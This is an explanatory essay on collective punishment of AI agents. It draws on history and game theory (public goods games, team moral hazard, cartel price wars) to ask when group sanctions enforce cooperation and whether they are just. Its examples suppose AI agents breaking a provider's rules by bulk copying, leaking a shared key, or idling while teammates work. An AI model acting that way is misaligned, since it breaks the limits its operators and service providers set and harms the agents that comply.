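# Collective punishment among AI agents: how it could enforce cooperation, and whether it is just

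## What collective punishment is and how it differs from similar practices

Collective punishment penalises every member of a group for something only one or some of them did. Most of what people know about it comes from armies, villages, schools and courts, but it is now relevant to software too, because AI agents increasingly work in groups. An AI agent is a system, now usually a language model with tools, that pursues a task by taking actions over many steps. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for it.

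Suppose ten AI agents share a paid data service whose rules forbid bulk copying. One agent copies the entire database, and the provider suspends all ten, including the nine that followed the rules. The ten agents may belong to unrelated operators, or they may be instances of the same model, meaning separate running copies that each have their own context and memory.

A sanction is a penalty that someone imposes on an agent for breaking a rule. Suspending only the copier would have been an individual sanction. Suspending all ten agents for the copier's breach is a collective punishment, or group sanction, whether or not the other nine knew about the breach or could have stopped it. Some formal models call this "implicated punishment". An agent is pivotal when its own choice decides whether the group is punished, which happens only if all the others comply.

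The nine agents broke no rule, and philosophers have long doubted whether anyone can "punish" people in that position. Thomsen (2022), in *What is punishment?*, starts from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's account of the standard case, in which punishment is unpleasant, is for an offence against legal rules, falls on an actual or supposed offender, is administered intentionally by other human beings, and is imposed with the authority of the legal system. The nine agents do not meet the third condition. Antony Flew, on whose work Hart drew, was more willing in *The Justification of Punishment* to apply the word to single cases, but thought that a whole system of hurting scapegoats could scarcely count as a system of punishment. Thomsen gives the example of a soldier who sneaks out to a diner, after which the instructor halves the next day's rations for everyone else in the squad. Thomsen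 has no firm intuition about whether the squad is being punished, and expects many readers to have none either. The label matters little because, as Hart himself warned, even if we define punishment so that only the guilty can receive it, we still have to ask whether it is right to do something very similar to the innocent.

### The public goods game

The case for threatening a whole group starts from the public goods game, in which each contribution benefits the group more than it costs but returns less than that cost to the contributor. For example, ten agents might each receive 10 credits, which they can either keep or pay into a common pool. The organiser triples the pool and splits it equally among all ten agents, including those who contributed nothing. Each credit in the pool is therefore worth 3 credits to the group but only 0.3 to the agent that contributed it.

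| Agents that contribute | Each contributor ends with | Each non-contributor ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | – |
| 9 | 27 | 37 |
| 1 | 3 | 13 |
| 0 | – | 10 |

An agent ends up with 7 more credits if it keeps its own than if it contributes them, whatever the others do. It gets 37 rather than 30 when the other nine contribute, and 10 rather than 3 when none of them do. If all ten agents care only about their own credits and therefore keep them, each finishes with 10, when each could have had 30. An agent that takes the group's benefit without contributing is called a free rider.

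The obvious remedy is peer policing, in which group members watch, restrain, report or punish one another, but it has the same problem. Suppose nine agents contribute and one rides free, and any of the nine can spend 4 credits to watch the free rider closely enough to make it contribute. Every share then rises from 27 to 30 credits. The watcher gains 3 credits but spends 4, so it ends with 26 instead of the 27 it would have had by doing nothing. The other eight contributors each gain 3 credits without spending any on policing. They are second-order free riders, meaning agents that cooperate but leave the costly work of policing to others.

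A group sanction is meant to make watching the other agents worth its cost. If the provider will suspend all ten agents for one agent's breach, not watching may cost an agent far more than the 4 credits it would spend on watching. Whether watching becomes worthwhile depends on the size of the penalty, the size of the group and what each agent expects the others to do.

### Five practices that resemble it

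When a group punishes only the offender, the punishment is individual, even though many people carry it out. In *Decimatio*, a study of Roman military discipline, Taylor (2022) describes the *fustuarium*, in which soldiers cudgelled a comrade who had stolen in camp or failed to keep watch. The same holds if nine agents refuse to deal with a tenth that cheated them.

A fine on a company is harder to classify. Marion Smiley, in *From Moral Agency to Collective Wrongs*, holds that collective moral responsibility belongs to the group itself and cannot be divided among its members. On that view, a court that fines a company punishes one agent, even if the employees later lose their bonuses. By contrast, Jeremy Bentham's *The Rationale of Punishment* (published in English in 1830 from manuscripts of the 1770s) gives the punishment of a whole corporation for the misdeeds of some of its members as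 an English example of collective punishment. The difference lies in whom the punisher targets. A fine paid from the treasury for a board's decision is a sanction on the organisation, while docking every employee's wages because one of them cheated is collective punishment. In a partnership of three people the distinction nearly disappears, since the firm's money is more or less their own.

Collective punishment also differs from liability for someone else's wrong. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for harm an employee does. Under joint and several liability, a victim can recover the entire loss from any one of several injurers. Both exist mainly to compensate, which limits what can be recovered. Dillbary and Miceli (2023), in *Of Sinners & Scapegoats*, explain the difference through what they call dilution. In a civil case the total cannot exceed the harm, so two defendants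 can expect to pay half each and three a third each. A criminal sanction is not diluted, because every member of the group serves the whole sentence. The two practices overlap somewhat, because liability also deters, and an employer who has paid for an employee's mistake will usually deal with the employee.

Containment can impose the same losses as collective punishment without being punishment. Suppose the copier may have passed malicious instructions to the other nine agents, and the provider suspends all ten until engineers have inspected them. The provider would have done the same if nobody had broken a rule, and it has reason to release each agent as soon as engineers find it clean. Under what Thomsen calls the response condition, an act is punishment only if it responds to a wrongdoing. Real providers may well want both to contain and to punish, and agents that foresee a group-wide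 suspension have a reason to prevent it whatever the motive.

Nearly every sanction hurts someone besides its target, as when a child loses a parent to prison. Bentham called this "naturally extravasating" punishment, meaning punishment that overflows from the guilty onto the guiltless. In the *Rationale of Punishment* he argued that such overflow can never be a sufficient reason not to punish, because otherwise no legislature could punish anybody. He distinguished it from cases in which the law expressly provides that a guiltless person shall suffer along with the offender. That distinction separates a side effect from a collective punishment, though not everyone draws the line there. Dillbary and Miceli count sobriety checkpoints, profiling and mass arrests as collective punishments because they burden innocent people in order to find a culprit. Their usage includes much ordinary policing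 and does not distinguish searching a group from penalising it.

### Decimation, a school class and a shared key

Decimation, the usual example of collective punishment, fits the definition badly when only the guilty draw lots. Taylor quotes an account by Polybius, a Greek historian who wrote around 150 BC. When whole units deserted their posts, the tribune brought forward the men guilty of leaving the ranks and drew lots among them, and about one in ten were clubbed to death. The rest ate barley instead of wheat and had to camp outside the defences. In the *Rationale of Punishment*, Bentham called punishment by lot among offending soldiers "random pardon", because all of them deserved the penalty and most escaped it. Decimation becomes collective punishment when the innocent have to draw lots too. That may have happened in 471 BC, when, according to Livy, the consul Appius Claudius executed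 the soldiers who had lost their weapons and the centurions who had deserted, then decimated the rest of the army, where even men who had stood their ground could have been chosen to die.

Decimation counts as collective punishment even though a lottery decides who is punished. *Collective Responsibility* (Miceli, 2013) treats punishing one random member as a scaled-down version of punishing them all, since everyone faces a share of the risk. But decimation is weak evidence that terror keeps groups in line. Taylor finds only three reported instances before 72 BC, all poorly documented, and ten occasions between the 270s and 71 BC when failed units or their officers received milder penalties, such as barley rations, loss of pay or having to eat standing up.

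A teacher might fine a whole class of thirty because one pupil broke a window and nobody owned up. If the repair costs £150 and each pupil pays £5, the fines are joint compensation. If each pupil pays £20, the class pays £600, and the £450 beyond the repair cost is punishment.

The shared access key is probably the most common of the three cases among AI agents, and it is the hardest to classify because the server logs would look the same whatever the provider believed or intended. A key is a string of characters that a service uses to recognise a customer. Suppose the ten agents shared one key, and the provider revoked it after the copying. If the provider believed it had a single customer, it meant to impose an individual sanction, and the other nine lost their access as a side effect. If it revoked the key because the copier had leaked it to strangers, that was containment. If it knew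 that ten agents used the key, could have cut off the copier alone, and chose to cut off everyone as a lesson, it punished them collectively.

### From the community to the individual

Some of the oldest surviving laws make a community pay for a crime it did not commit. In the Ancient History Sourcebook's *Code of Hammurabi*, which dates the Babylonian code to about 1780 BCE, a captured robber must die. If the robber escapes, the victim swears to the amount of the loss, and the community on whose land the robbery took place repays it. These payments, which include one mina of silver to the relatives of a stolen person, are closer to insurance than to punishment.

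English law threatened communities more openly. *The Statute of Winchester*, which Edward I issued in 1285, begins with a complaint that jurors would rather let crimes against strangers pass than accuse their neighbours. It made the whole hundred, a subdivision of a county, answerable for every robbery within it and for the damages, unless its people produced the offenders within forty days. The king expected them to stop concealing felons, "for fear of the pain more than for fear of any oath". Many of his subjects evidently thought this very harsh, and he delayed the penalty until the following Easter to see whether they would improve without it. Courts also penalised communities for not helping. In a record from medieval Oxford, reproduced by ORB, an online reference book for medieval studies, a clerk kills another clerk and flees, and the suburb of North Osney becomes liable to a fine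 because it failed to pursue him. The fine could be read as collective punishment for the killing or as a sanction on the suburb for its own failure, and any rule that obliges members of a group to police one another is ambiguous in the same way.

Under Roman noxal liability, as Miceli describes it, the head of a household, rather than a community, was liable for wrongs that his sons or slaves committed. He could pay the damages or hand over the wrongdoer, which capped his loss at the value of the dependant, but he usually lost that choice if he had taken part in the wrong himself.

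Miceli argues that group liability was common in ancient societies because people saw punishment as revenge, which required that somebody be punished, and because no central authority could find the actual offender. As governments grew stronger and detection improved, they could take more care not to punish the wrong person. Modern criminal law mostly punishes only individuals, and the Fourth Geneva Convention forbids the collective punishment of protected persons in war. Miceli agrees with the philosopher Joel Feinberg that collective responsibility declined because the conditions that once made it reasonable had become rare, not because individual responsibility is "an eternal law of reason". If that is right, the practice could become reasonable again wherever those conditions return, and they might return in a population of anonymous, easily copied software agents.

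### Three reasons for punishing a group

People usually defend group sanctions by claiming that the culprit is unknown, that the members can police one another, or that the members share the blame. Any of these claims may be false of a particular group.

When the culprit is unknown, punishing everyone in the group ensures that the offender is punished. In the *Rationale of Punishment*, Bentham accepted collective punishment only when it was necessary, and he first wanted proof that the guilty could not be punished without the innocent. By that standard, anyone who wants to punish a whole group of AI agents should first show that separate keys and decent logs could not have identified the one that broke the rule.

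The argument from policing can apply even when a group's members have done nothing wrong. The press article *Collective sanctions widely realized* quotes the law professor Daryl Levinson as saying that members may be well placed to identify, monitor and control the people responsible, and that the threat of sanctions can motivate them to do so. For AI agents, the argument depends on whether they can observe and restrain one another, and whether a threat would lead them to report a breach rather than help hide it.

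Shared blame is the most intuitive of the three defences and the least stable. Miceli notes that modern group sanctions tend to fall on people whom the punisher regards as partly culpable, such as the citizens of a state that harbours terrorists. But if every member is at fault, each is being punished for their own conduct, and the sanction is individual rather than collective. The defence is only needed when some members did less than the offender, or nothing. Whether it applies here depends on what the other nine agents did wrong, and on whether an AI agent can be to blame at all.

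## When a fine on the whole group makes cooperation worthwhile

A fine on the whole group can make contributing the better choice for a selfish agent if the other members are likely to contribute too. In the ten-agent game, an agent gained 7 credits by keeping its own 10 out of the pool. Suppose the organiser now fines every agent 8 credits whenever at least one of them keeps its credits. If the other nine contribute, an agent ends with 30 credits by contributing and 37 − 8 = 29 by keeping its own, so it does better to contribute. But if one of the nine keeps its credits, every agent is fined whatever this agent does. It then ends with 19 credits if it contributes and 26 if it does not, so it again gains 7 credits by not contributing.

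### Checks, group fines and peer fines

*Evolution of public cooperation in a monitored society with implicated punishment* (Chen, Sasaki and Perc, 2015) models groups that are checked occasionally and whose members can also punish one another. Its results are purely theoretical, with no human subjects or AI agents.

Groups of N players, drawn at random from a large population, play a public goods game in which each contribution is c and the multiplier r is more than 1 but less than N. An inspector then checks the group with probability p and, if there is at least one free rider, fines every member d. With probability q, this fine provokes each contributor to impose a further fine β on every free rider in the group. The contributor pays a smaller amount α for each free rider it punishes.

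To see when full cooperation can last, take a player whose N − 1 partners all contribute. A contributor gets back r/N of whatever it pays in, so by withholding its contribution it saves (1 − r/N)c. Against that, there is a probability p of a check. If the check comes, the lone free rider pays d to the inspector and β to each partner that decides to punish, and on average q(N − 1) of them will. Free riding is therefore a losing choice when

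dp + pq(N − 1)β > (1 − r/N)c.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with groups of five and a multiplier of 3. The contribution and both fines are 1, and each contributor has a 50% chance of punishing. The gain from free riding is then 0.4. The table shows what a player can expect if its four partners contribute.

| Chance of a check | Contributor ends with | Free rider's share of the pool | Expected group fine | Expected peer fines | Free rider ends with |
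|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

When checks happen 10% of the time, the expected penalty of 0.3 is less than the gain from not contributing, and cooperation dies out however many players contributed at the start. If checks happen half the time, the expected penalty rises to 1.5, and a population of contributors keeps contributing. Cooperation can last once the chance of a check passes about 13%, but that threshold would be 40% if the members never punished one another.

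In the model, a behaviour "dies out" when another behaviour earns more and spreads through the population in its place. The result carries over to AI agents only if something also favours higher-earning behaviour among them. For instance, operators might copy the settings of the highest-earning agents, or agents might work out their own interest and act on it.

### Why free riding can persist

The inequality describes a population that already cooperates. For any other population, what matters is how much better a contributor does than a free rider when a share x of all players contribute. Chen and colleagues' equation for this, slightly rearranged, is

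dp·xᴺ⁻¹ + pq(N − 1)βx − pq(N − 1)α(1 − x) − (1 − r/N)c.

The second term is the peer fines that a contributor avoids, the third is what it spends on punishing others, and the last is the net cost of contributing. The group fine appears only in the first term, where xᴺ⁻¹ is the chance that all of a player's partners contribute, making the player pivotal. In groups of five, this chance is about 66% when nine players in ten contribute, but only 6% when half do.

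When nobody contributes, x is zero, and so are both terms that favour contributing. A lone contributor would bear the cost of contributing, still pay the group fine, and perhaps spend more on punishing its partners. Universal free riding is therefore always stable, and Chen and colleagues stress that no choice of fine, checking rate, peer punishment or group size changes this. A large enough group fine adds a second stable outcome, in which everybody contributes. This turns the public goods game into a coordination game, where the best choice depends on what others do, as with choosing which side of the road to drive on.

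A tipping point separates the two outcomes. In the example with checks half the time and a punishing cost of 0.3, the equation gives a tipping point of about 51% contributors. Above that share cooperation spreads to everyone, and below it cooperation disappears. Without peer punishment the tipping point is about 95%, so the group fine alone can preserve nearly complete cooperation but can hardly create it.

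An individual fine deters free riding better than a group fine of the same size. If the inspector fined only the free riders 1 unit each, again checking half the time, a free rider would gain 0.4 but lose 0.5 on average in fines. Each member would then do better by contributing whatever the others did, even without peer punishment, so universal free riding would no longer be stable. An inspector who can tell who broke the rule therefore has no deterrence-based reason to prefer the group fine. A group fine can also leave everyone worse off than no fine at all, because when nobody contributes, each member earns nothing from the pool and loses an average of 0.5 a round in fines.

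A heavier group fine strengthens the deterrent surprisingly little in this model. In the example, making the fine ten times larger lowers the tipping point only from 51% to 42%, while raising the chance of a check from 50% to 90% lowers it to 39%. A heavier fine matters only to pivotal players, who are few when free riding is common, whereas each extra check also gives contributors another chance to punish free riders.

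A joint fine can produce two stable outcomes even with only two players. In *Collective versus Random Fining*, Alpízar, Requate and Schram (2004) designed a game in which two firms each clean up between zero and three units of pollution. The regulator sees only the total cleaned up, pays the firms a subsidy for that total, and fines them jointly if it falls short of four units. When both firms clean up two units, each earns 74, and a firm that cut back to one would earn 72. When both clean up only one unit, each earns 47, and a firm that raised its effort to two would drop to 32, so neither can escape the worse outcome alone. Costa Rican coffee-mill managers and students who played the game settled on a stable outcome less often than the theory predicts.

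A population is less likely to stay stuck in universal free riding if it is finite and players sometimes change their behaviour at random. Chen and colleagues simulated 50 players with a small rate of random switching. The population could then drift across the tipping point in either direction, and with frequent checks, high fines or reliable peer punishment it spent most of its time near full cooperation. A group of AI agents might also start on the cooperative side of the tipping point, since their operators can instruct them all to contribute, but they might not stay there. In the experiments of *Avalon-M1* (2026), AI agents trained on collective rewards became less cooperative in a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating benefits a player only if the others cooperate too. The share cooperating fell from 98% to 56%.

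The gap between 51% and 95% also shows how much the result in this model depends on peer punishment. Chen and colleagues fix the probability of peer punishment, so they do not explain why members would punish one another when second-order free riders would earn more. They also assume that peer fines fall only on free riders. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that simulated groups of language-model agents punished higher contributors more. Among agents like those, peer punishment would discourage contributing, and even the 95% figure would be optimistic.

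### Making every member pivotal

An all-or-nothing fine creates the trap because once one member has broken the rule, a second breach adds nothing to the fine. A charge that rises with the total harm avoids this problem. Spraggon (2007) tested such a charge on groups of six people in *Exogenous Targeting Instruments Under Differing Information Conditions*. Each person chose a number representing pollution, and higher numbers brought higher private earnings. In the simplest version, everyone's maximum was 100 and the group's target was 150. Every member paid 0.3 for each unit the group's total was above the target and received 0.3 for each unit it was below.

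A subject gains more than 0.3 from the last unit of pollution when producing fewer than 25 units, and less than 0.3 when producing more. So 25 is the best choice whatever the other five do. The average total in these groups was between 151 and 175, depending on how much the subjects knew about each other. Unrestrained subjects would have produced 600. But individual subjects often missed their own best number, and the groups came close to the target partly because the errors offset one another.

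This solution can cost innocent members more than the offender. If five members choose 25 and the sixth chooses 100, the total is 75 over the target and everybody pays 22.5. The sixth gains 11.25 in private earnings, so its net loss is 11.25, half that of each other member. The charge also requires a harm that can be measured in amounts. A provider could apply it to the total load that ten agents place on a shared server, but not easily to a single leaked password.

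Some tasks do not trap a group in universal free riding. *Collective punishment is more effective than collective reward for promoting cooperation* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2015) modelled a snowdrift game, in which one contributor is enough to produce the benefit for everyone, as when one driver clears a blocked road. The penalty fell on all players and grew as the number of contributors shrank. Universal free riding was unstable because the benefit to even a lone contributor outweighed the effort, and full cooperation was stable above a certain level of punishment. A group sanction is thus safer when a single agent's effort is worthwhile even if no one else contributes.

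### How large should the group be?

A larger group pulls in two directions. Each member gets back less of its own contribution and is less likely to be pivotal, but a free rider faces more potential punishers. Chen and colleagues found that groups of intermediate size do worst. With checks half the time and the other figures as before, their equation gives these tipping points:

| Group size | Share of contributors needed, with peer punishment | Share needed, group fine only |
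|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44% | 79% |
| 5 | 51% | 95% |
| 6 | 53% | cooperation never stable |
| 10 | 47% | cooperation never stable |
| 20 | 37% | cooperation never stable |
| 50 | 29% | cooperation never stable |

Six is the worst group size for cooperation when members punish one another. Without peer punishment, cooperation becomes harder to sustain as the group grows, and a fine of 1 cannot sustain it in groups of six or more. The good results for large groups therefore depend entirely on peer punishment, and on the assumption that every contributor may impose the full peer fine on every free rider. Under this rule, a lone free rider in a group of 20 can expect 4.75 in peer fines, more than five times what it gains. But people may well not bother to punish someone whom nine neighbours have already punished.

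The prediction conflicts with the best field evidence. *Nonlinear effects of group size on collective action and resource outcomes* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2013) studied the Wolong Nature Reserve in Sichuan, where the authorities pay about 1,100 rural households to guard parcels of forest against illegal logging. The administrators first wanted to give each household its own parcel, but the boundaries were too hard to draw, so they assigned many parcels to groups of up to 16 households. Households could not choose their group. When inspectors find illegal logging in a parcel, every household in its group loses the same amount of pay, unless the group has reported the loggers.

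Groups of intermediate size did best. Households in groups of eight or nine patrolled most, at 9.2 working days a year each, and forest cover grew most in parcels with nine households, by 15.8% between 2001 and 2007. Yang and colleagues estimated that each additional household raised the chance that a household would skip its patrols by 15%, but also strengthened enforcement within the group by 10%. Strong enforcement, in which the group docked shirkers' pay or reproached them, cut free riding by 52%.

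Chen and colleagues built their model with this reserve in mind, and they attribute the disagreement partly to the narrow range of group sizes there. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the model does worst at sizes within that range. A more likely reason is that the model and the Wolong study measure different things. In the model, failing to contribute is the breach that triggers the fine. In Wolong, a household that stays at home breaks no logging law. Its absence only makes it more likely that somebody else's logging will go unreported, and a group that reports in time pays nothing. Yang and colleagues also measured days of work, which can vary by degrees, while the model's players contribute fully or not at all.

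Nobody assigned group sizes at random in the field study, although Yang and colleagues controlled for distance, pay and other differences between households. They expect the best size to vary from place to place, and note that Wolong is a showcase reserve with unusually good funding for inspections. The shared deduction applied throughout, so their data can show which groups coped best with it, but not whether the forest would have fared worse without it.

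Theoretical results on group size also conflict. Wang, Su and Wang (2021), in *Evolution of cooperation with joint liability*, modelled a lender who deals with borrowers one at a time and stops lending to all of them after meeting a set number of defaulters. This is closer than a fine to an AI service cutting off a whole group, because nobody takes money from the honest borrowers, but those still waiting get no loan. In this model, an intermediate number of borrowers was best for cooperation. Much of the contrast with Chen and colleagues may arise because Wang and colleagues reduce each peer fine as the group grows, which limits the total a defaulter can lose. The models differ in other ways too, and anyone choosing a group size for AI agents would first need to know how many of them would punish a breach.

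In the lending model, a group sanction can also help by reducing the advantage of defaulting. Suppose a loan is worth 2 to a borrower who repays and 3 to one who defaults, and the lender stops at the first default. With ten defaulters in the group, a borrower who repays can expect to earn 0.18 and a defaulter 0.30, because most borrowers of either kind never get a loan. Defaulting still earns more, but its advantage has shrunk from 1 to 0.12, and a modest peer fine can now outweigh it. Wang and colleagues calculate that without joint liability, the peer fine must exceed the cost of punishing by four times the size of the loan before cooperation prevails. With a strict lender and a large group, it need only exceed the cost of punishing. In an infinitely large population, universal default remains stable, as universal free riding does under the group fine.

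### Accidental breaches

In all of these models, agents break rules only by choice. Real agents also break them by accident, for example when they misread an instruction or repeat a request that had already gone through. Suppose 50 agents all try to comply, but each has an independent 2% chance of slipping per check. The chance that none of them slips is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so about 64% of checks end in a fine on everybody. That averages about 32 individual fines per check, nearly all on agents that did nothing wrong, compared with one if only the agents that slipped were fined.

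Accidents also weaken the deterrent. An agent in this group that breaks the rule on purpose raises the chance of a fine from 64% to 100%, an increase of 36 percentage points. Under an individual sanction, it would raise its own chance from 2% to 100%, an increase of 98 points. The group fine would therefore have to be about 2.7 times as large as the individual one to deter a deliberate breach equally well, and it would still fall on everyone in most checks.

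A group of only ten such agents would be fined much less often, in 18% of checks. Greater reliability would also help, since 50 agents that each slip once in a thousand times would trigger the fine in about 5% of checks. The fine would also be rarer if slips coincided, as they might among copies of one model, though more agents would have slipped each time.

The inspector could instead fine the group only when four or more of the 50 agents had broken the rule. Accidents alone would then trigger the fine in under 2% of checks. But an agent that broke the rule deliberately would raise the chance of a fine only to about 7%, which would hardly deter it. Wang and colleagues found that the least tolerant lender promotes cooperation most, but their lender never misjudges anyone. They leave mistaken judgements as an open problem, and note that a single error about an honest borrower could deprive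 the whole group of loans.

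## Punishing a group because the culprit cannot be identified

Chen and colleagues assume an inspector who always knows whether somebody in the group broke the rule. But outsiders often see only a poor joint result, such as a dataset full of errors or a slow server, and cannot tell which member caused it, or whether any member did. Economists have worked out what punishment can achieve under this uncertainty for work teams, cartels and crowds of strangers. Their results are theorems about self-interested players. A little real-world evidence comes from a railway cartel of the 1880s, but none comes from AI agents.

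### A team paid only for its joint output

Suppose four AI agents clean a dataset for a client who can judge the finished product but cannot see who cleaned what. Each agent that works properly adds 10 credits to the dataset's value and spends 6 on computing. If all four work and split the 40 credits equally, each ends with 4. If one idles while the others work, it spends nothing and still gets a quarter of the 30 credits, so it ends with 7.5 and the others with 1.5 each.

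No way of splitting the total among the four agents would deter all of them from idling. To deter an agent, the team must cut that agent's pay by at least 6 credits when the total falls from 40 to 30. Since nobody knows who idled, it has to cut all four agents' pay by 6, or 24 credits altogether. The total has fallen by only 10, so the other 14 credits have to leave the team.

Holmstrom (1982) proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* that when team members can vary their effort smoothly, no rule that always shares out the whole output among them can make efficient effort an equilibrium, meaning an outcome from which no member gains by departing alone. Border's lecture notes on the proof, *Moral hazard in teams* (2004), explain why. At the efficient level, the burden of an agent's last bit of effort equals the value of the output it adds. If output falls slightly, any of the n members might be the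 one who slacked, so each member's pay has to fall by about as much as the output did, and the team's total pay by about n times as much.

A team that is willing to forfeit money can do better. Suppose each agent gets 10 credits if the dataset is worth 40, and nothing otherwise. An agent that idles then saves 6 credits but loses 10. As with a group fine, this deters an agent only if it expects the others to work.

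The threat is also hard to believe. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) notes that after a shortfall all the members would like to cancel the contract and share what they have produced. In the example, the three workers and the idler would all rather have 7.5 credits each than nothing. If the agents foresee this, they have no reason to fear the penalty. The team can solve the problem by promising the forfeited money to an outsider, who will then insist on collecting it. Holmstrom saw this as a job for a firm's owner, and concluded that firms in which ownership and labour are partly separate have an advantage over partnerships.

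The outsider now profits when the team fails. It gets nothing if all four agents work, but collects 30 credits if one idles. It could secretly pay one agent 5 credits to idle. That agent would end with 5 credits instead of 4, the outsider would keep 25, and the other three would each lose the 6 they had spent. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, give this kind of temptation as the reason firms rely on supervision more often than on forfeits, even though forfeits would save the cost of supervising.

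The same worry applies to any platform that takes deposits from groups of AI agents and keeps the money when a group fails an inspection. A platform that suspends the group instead of keeping the deposits gains nothing from a failure and probably loses revenue, so it has no reason to encourage failures. But it has a reason to lift the suspension early, which again makes the threat hard to believe.

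Rasmusen found a way to punish a team while keeping the money inside it, provided its members dislike risk. After a shortfall, a "scapegoat" contract picks one member by lot to pay a penalty, which the others share. A "massacre" contract penalises everyone except one randomly chosen member, who gets everything. The massacre contract exposes an idler to the greatest risk, so it can induce efficient effort among such members whenever any contract that keeps the money in the team can. After the draw, whoever has won will block any attempt to renegotiate.

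An agent that cares only about its average payoff would ignore these lotteries, since the 30 credits still come to 7.5 per agent on average. An operator with thousands of agents in many different teams would be nearly as indifferent, because its wins and losses would mostly cancel out. So these lotteries would probably do little to discipline large operators.

### Price wars that nobody deserves

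In Holmstrom's team, output depends only on effort, so a shortfall means that somebody idled. When luck matters too, a group may have to be willing to punish itself even though no member has done anything wrong. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) showed this for a cartel, a group of firms that agree to restrict output to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much its rivals produce. The price also depends on demand, which no firm observes directly.

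The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all raise their output for a fixed number of periods to the level they would choose without an agreement, and then restrict it again. These price wars hurt every member. Even if the others suspected one firm of cheating, they could not punish it separately, because they all sell the same product at the same price.

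A firm that overproduces earns more now but makes a price war more likely. With a suitable trigger price and length of war, the expected loss cancels the gain and no firm overproduces. Every price war in the model therefore begins with a fall in demand. The firms know this, because each can work out that its rivals had no reason to overproduce. They fight the war anyway, because overproducing would become profitable if they ignored low prices.

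Green and Porter argued that repeated price wars may hold a cartel together, whereas economists had usually taken them as a sign that firms were trying and failing to form one. They thought the American rail freight industry of the 1880s fitted their assumptions well. In an illustration with figures close to Porter's estimates for that industry, the price has a 2.5% chance each week of falling low enough to start a war, and a war lasts ten weeks. Such a cartel would spend a fifth of its time at war even if no member ever cheated. Green and Porter treat the railway data only as presumptive evidence, and the data cannot show what any firm was thinking.

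### What the noise costs

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) studies how noisy signals limit cooperation between partners who deal with each other repeatedly. It gives a simple formula for the least that a group must lose when its members are all in the same position and the only evidence is a shared signal that is either good or bad.

Suppose each player earns v per period when everyone cooperates, and would gain an extra h by cheating once. A bad signal appears with probability b if nobody cheats, and with probability Lb if one player does, so L is how many times likelier cheating makes it. After a bad signal, the group goes through a punishment that costs each player F in total, with future losses counted at their present value. Cheating raises a player's expected punishment by (L − 1)bF, so it does not pay if

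(L − 1)bF ≥ h.

Players who never cheat still see a bad signal with probability b, and so lose bF per period on average. The inequality shows that bF must be at least h/(L − 1). The best average payoff that the players can all have is therefore

v − h/(L − 1).

They cannot make up the loss by rewarding themselves after good signals, because they already plan to cooperate as fully as they can.

If bad signals appear 10% of the time without cheating and 30% of the time when one player cheats, L is 3. With a gain from cheating of 1, each bad signal must reduce every player's payoff by at least 5. At that minimum, the average loss is 0.5 per period, and a harsher punishment would increase it. Greater patience does not reduce the loss, although players need some patience for future losses of this size to matter to them.

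The loss grows quickly as one player's effect on the signal shrinks. In the table, bad signals still appear 10% of the time without cheating, and the gain from cheating is still 1.

| Chance of a bad signal if one player cheats | L | Smallest sufficient punishment, per player | Average loss per player per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| 12% | 1.2 | 50 | 5 |
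| 11% | 1.1 | 100 | 10 |

A weaker signal requires a heavier punishment to deter the same cheating, but innocent groups trigger the punishment as often as before. If cooperating is worth only 2 credits more per period than not cooperating, the players would lose more from the punishments in the last two rows than they would gain from cooperating, so they could not sustain cooperation this way.

Large groups are likely to have this problem, because one member usually makes little difference to a shared result. Among the 50 agents that each had a 2% chance of slipping, a deliberate breach makes a group fine only about 1.57 times likelier, so each agent loses on average at least 1.75 times what it could gain by cheating. If an inspector could check each agent separately, a breach would make that agent's fine 50 times likelier (L = 50), and the average loss would be only 0.02 times the gain.

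Waiting before judging the group can reduce the loss. Pearce and colleagues distinguish between making players more patient and giving them the signals sooner, which have the same effect only when monitoring is perfect. Suppose the players in the first example receive their signals two at a time and punish themselves only if both are bad. That happens 1% of the time if nobody cheats and 3% of the time if one player cheats once. The punishment now has to cost each player 50 instead of 5, but the average loss falls from 0.5 to 0.25 per period. The players must not see the first signal early, because after a good one they could cheat in the second period without risk. Showing AI agents a live error count could therefore make the group harder to discipline.

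In all of these schemes, the players punish themselves even though they all know that nobody has cheated. A provider that used such a scheme with AI agents would have to suspend whole groups that it believed were innocent. If it spared them, agents that could predict this leniency would have no reason to comply.

### Signals that point to one member

The losses are avoidable if different members' breaches leave different traces. Suppose one agent collects data and another formats it. Collection faults and formatting faults each appear 10% of the time if the agent assigned that task works properly and 30% of the time if it idles. Idling gains an agent 1 credit, as before. For each fault, the agent assigned that task pays the other 5 credits.

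Idling raises an agent's expected payment by 1 credit (20% of 5), which equals what it gains by idling. An agent that works properly pays 0.5 credits per period on average and receives 0.5 from the other agent. The signals are as noisy as before, and innocent agents still sometimes pay for faults they did not cause, but the pair as a whole loses nothing because each payment goes to the other agent.

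*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) generalised this idea to repeated games. Its central condition is that, under some patterns of play, deviations by different players never produce the same probabilities of public outcomes. If this condition holds, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each of them at least as much as it could secure alone.

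The players can shift future benefits between them instead of paying one another money, for example by having the collector take on more of the dull jobs after a collection fault. The shifts have to be small compared with what the players still expect to gain from each other, which is why the result requires patience. As the players become more patient, the loss from noise shrinks towards zero. With a single good-or-bad signal, the loss stays at h/(L − 1) or more however patient they are, because a bad signal does not show whose future benefits to reduce.

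Better measurement can also induce efficient effort in Holmstrom's team without an outsider. *Joint Production in Teams* considers n members whose output has m separate dimensions, and counts the choices they make in total. If that total divided by n − 1 is less than m, there is almost always a rule that shares out the whole output and induces efficient effort. With four agents that each choose only how hard to work, the result is 4/3, or about 1.33. Two measures of the dataset, such as its accuracy and its completeness, would therefore usually be enough, as long as the agents do not all affect both in the same way.

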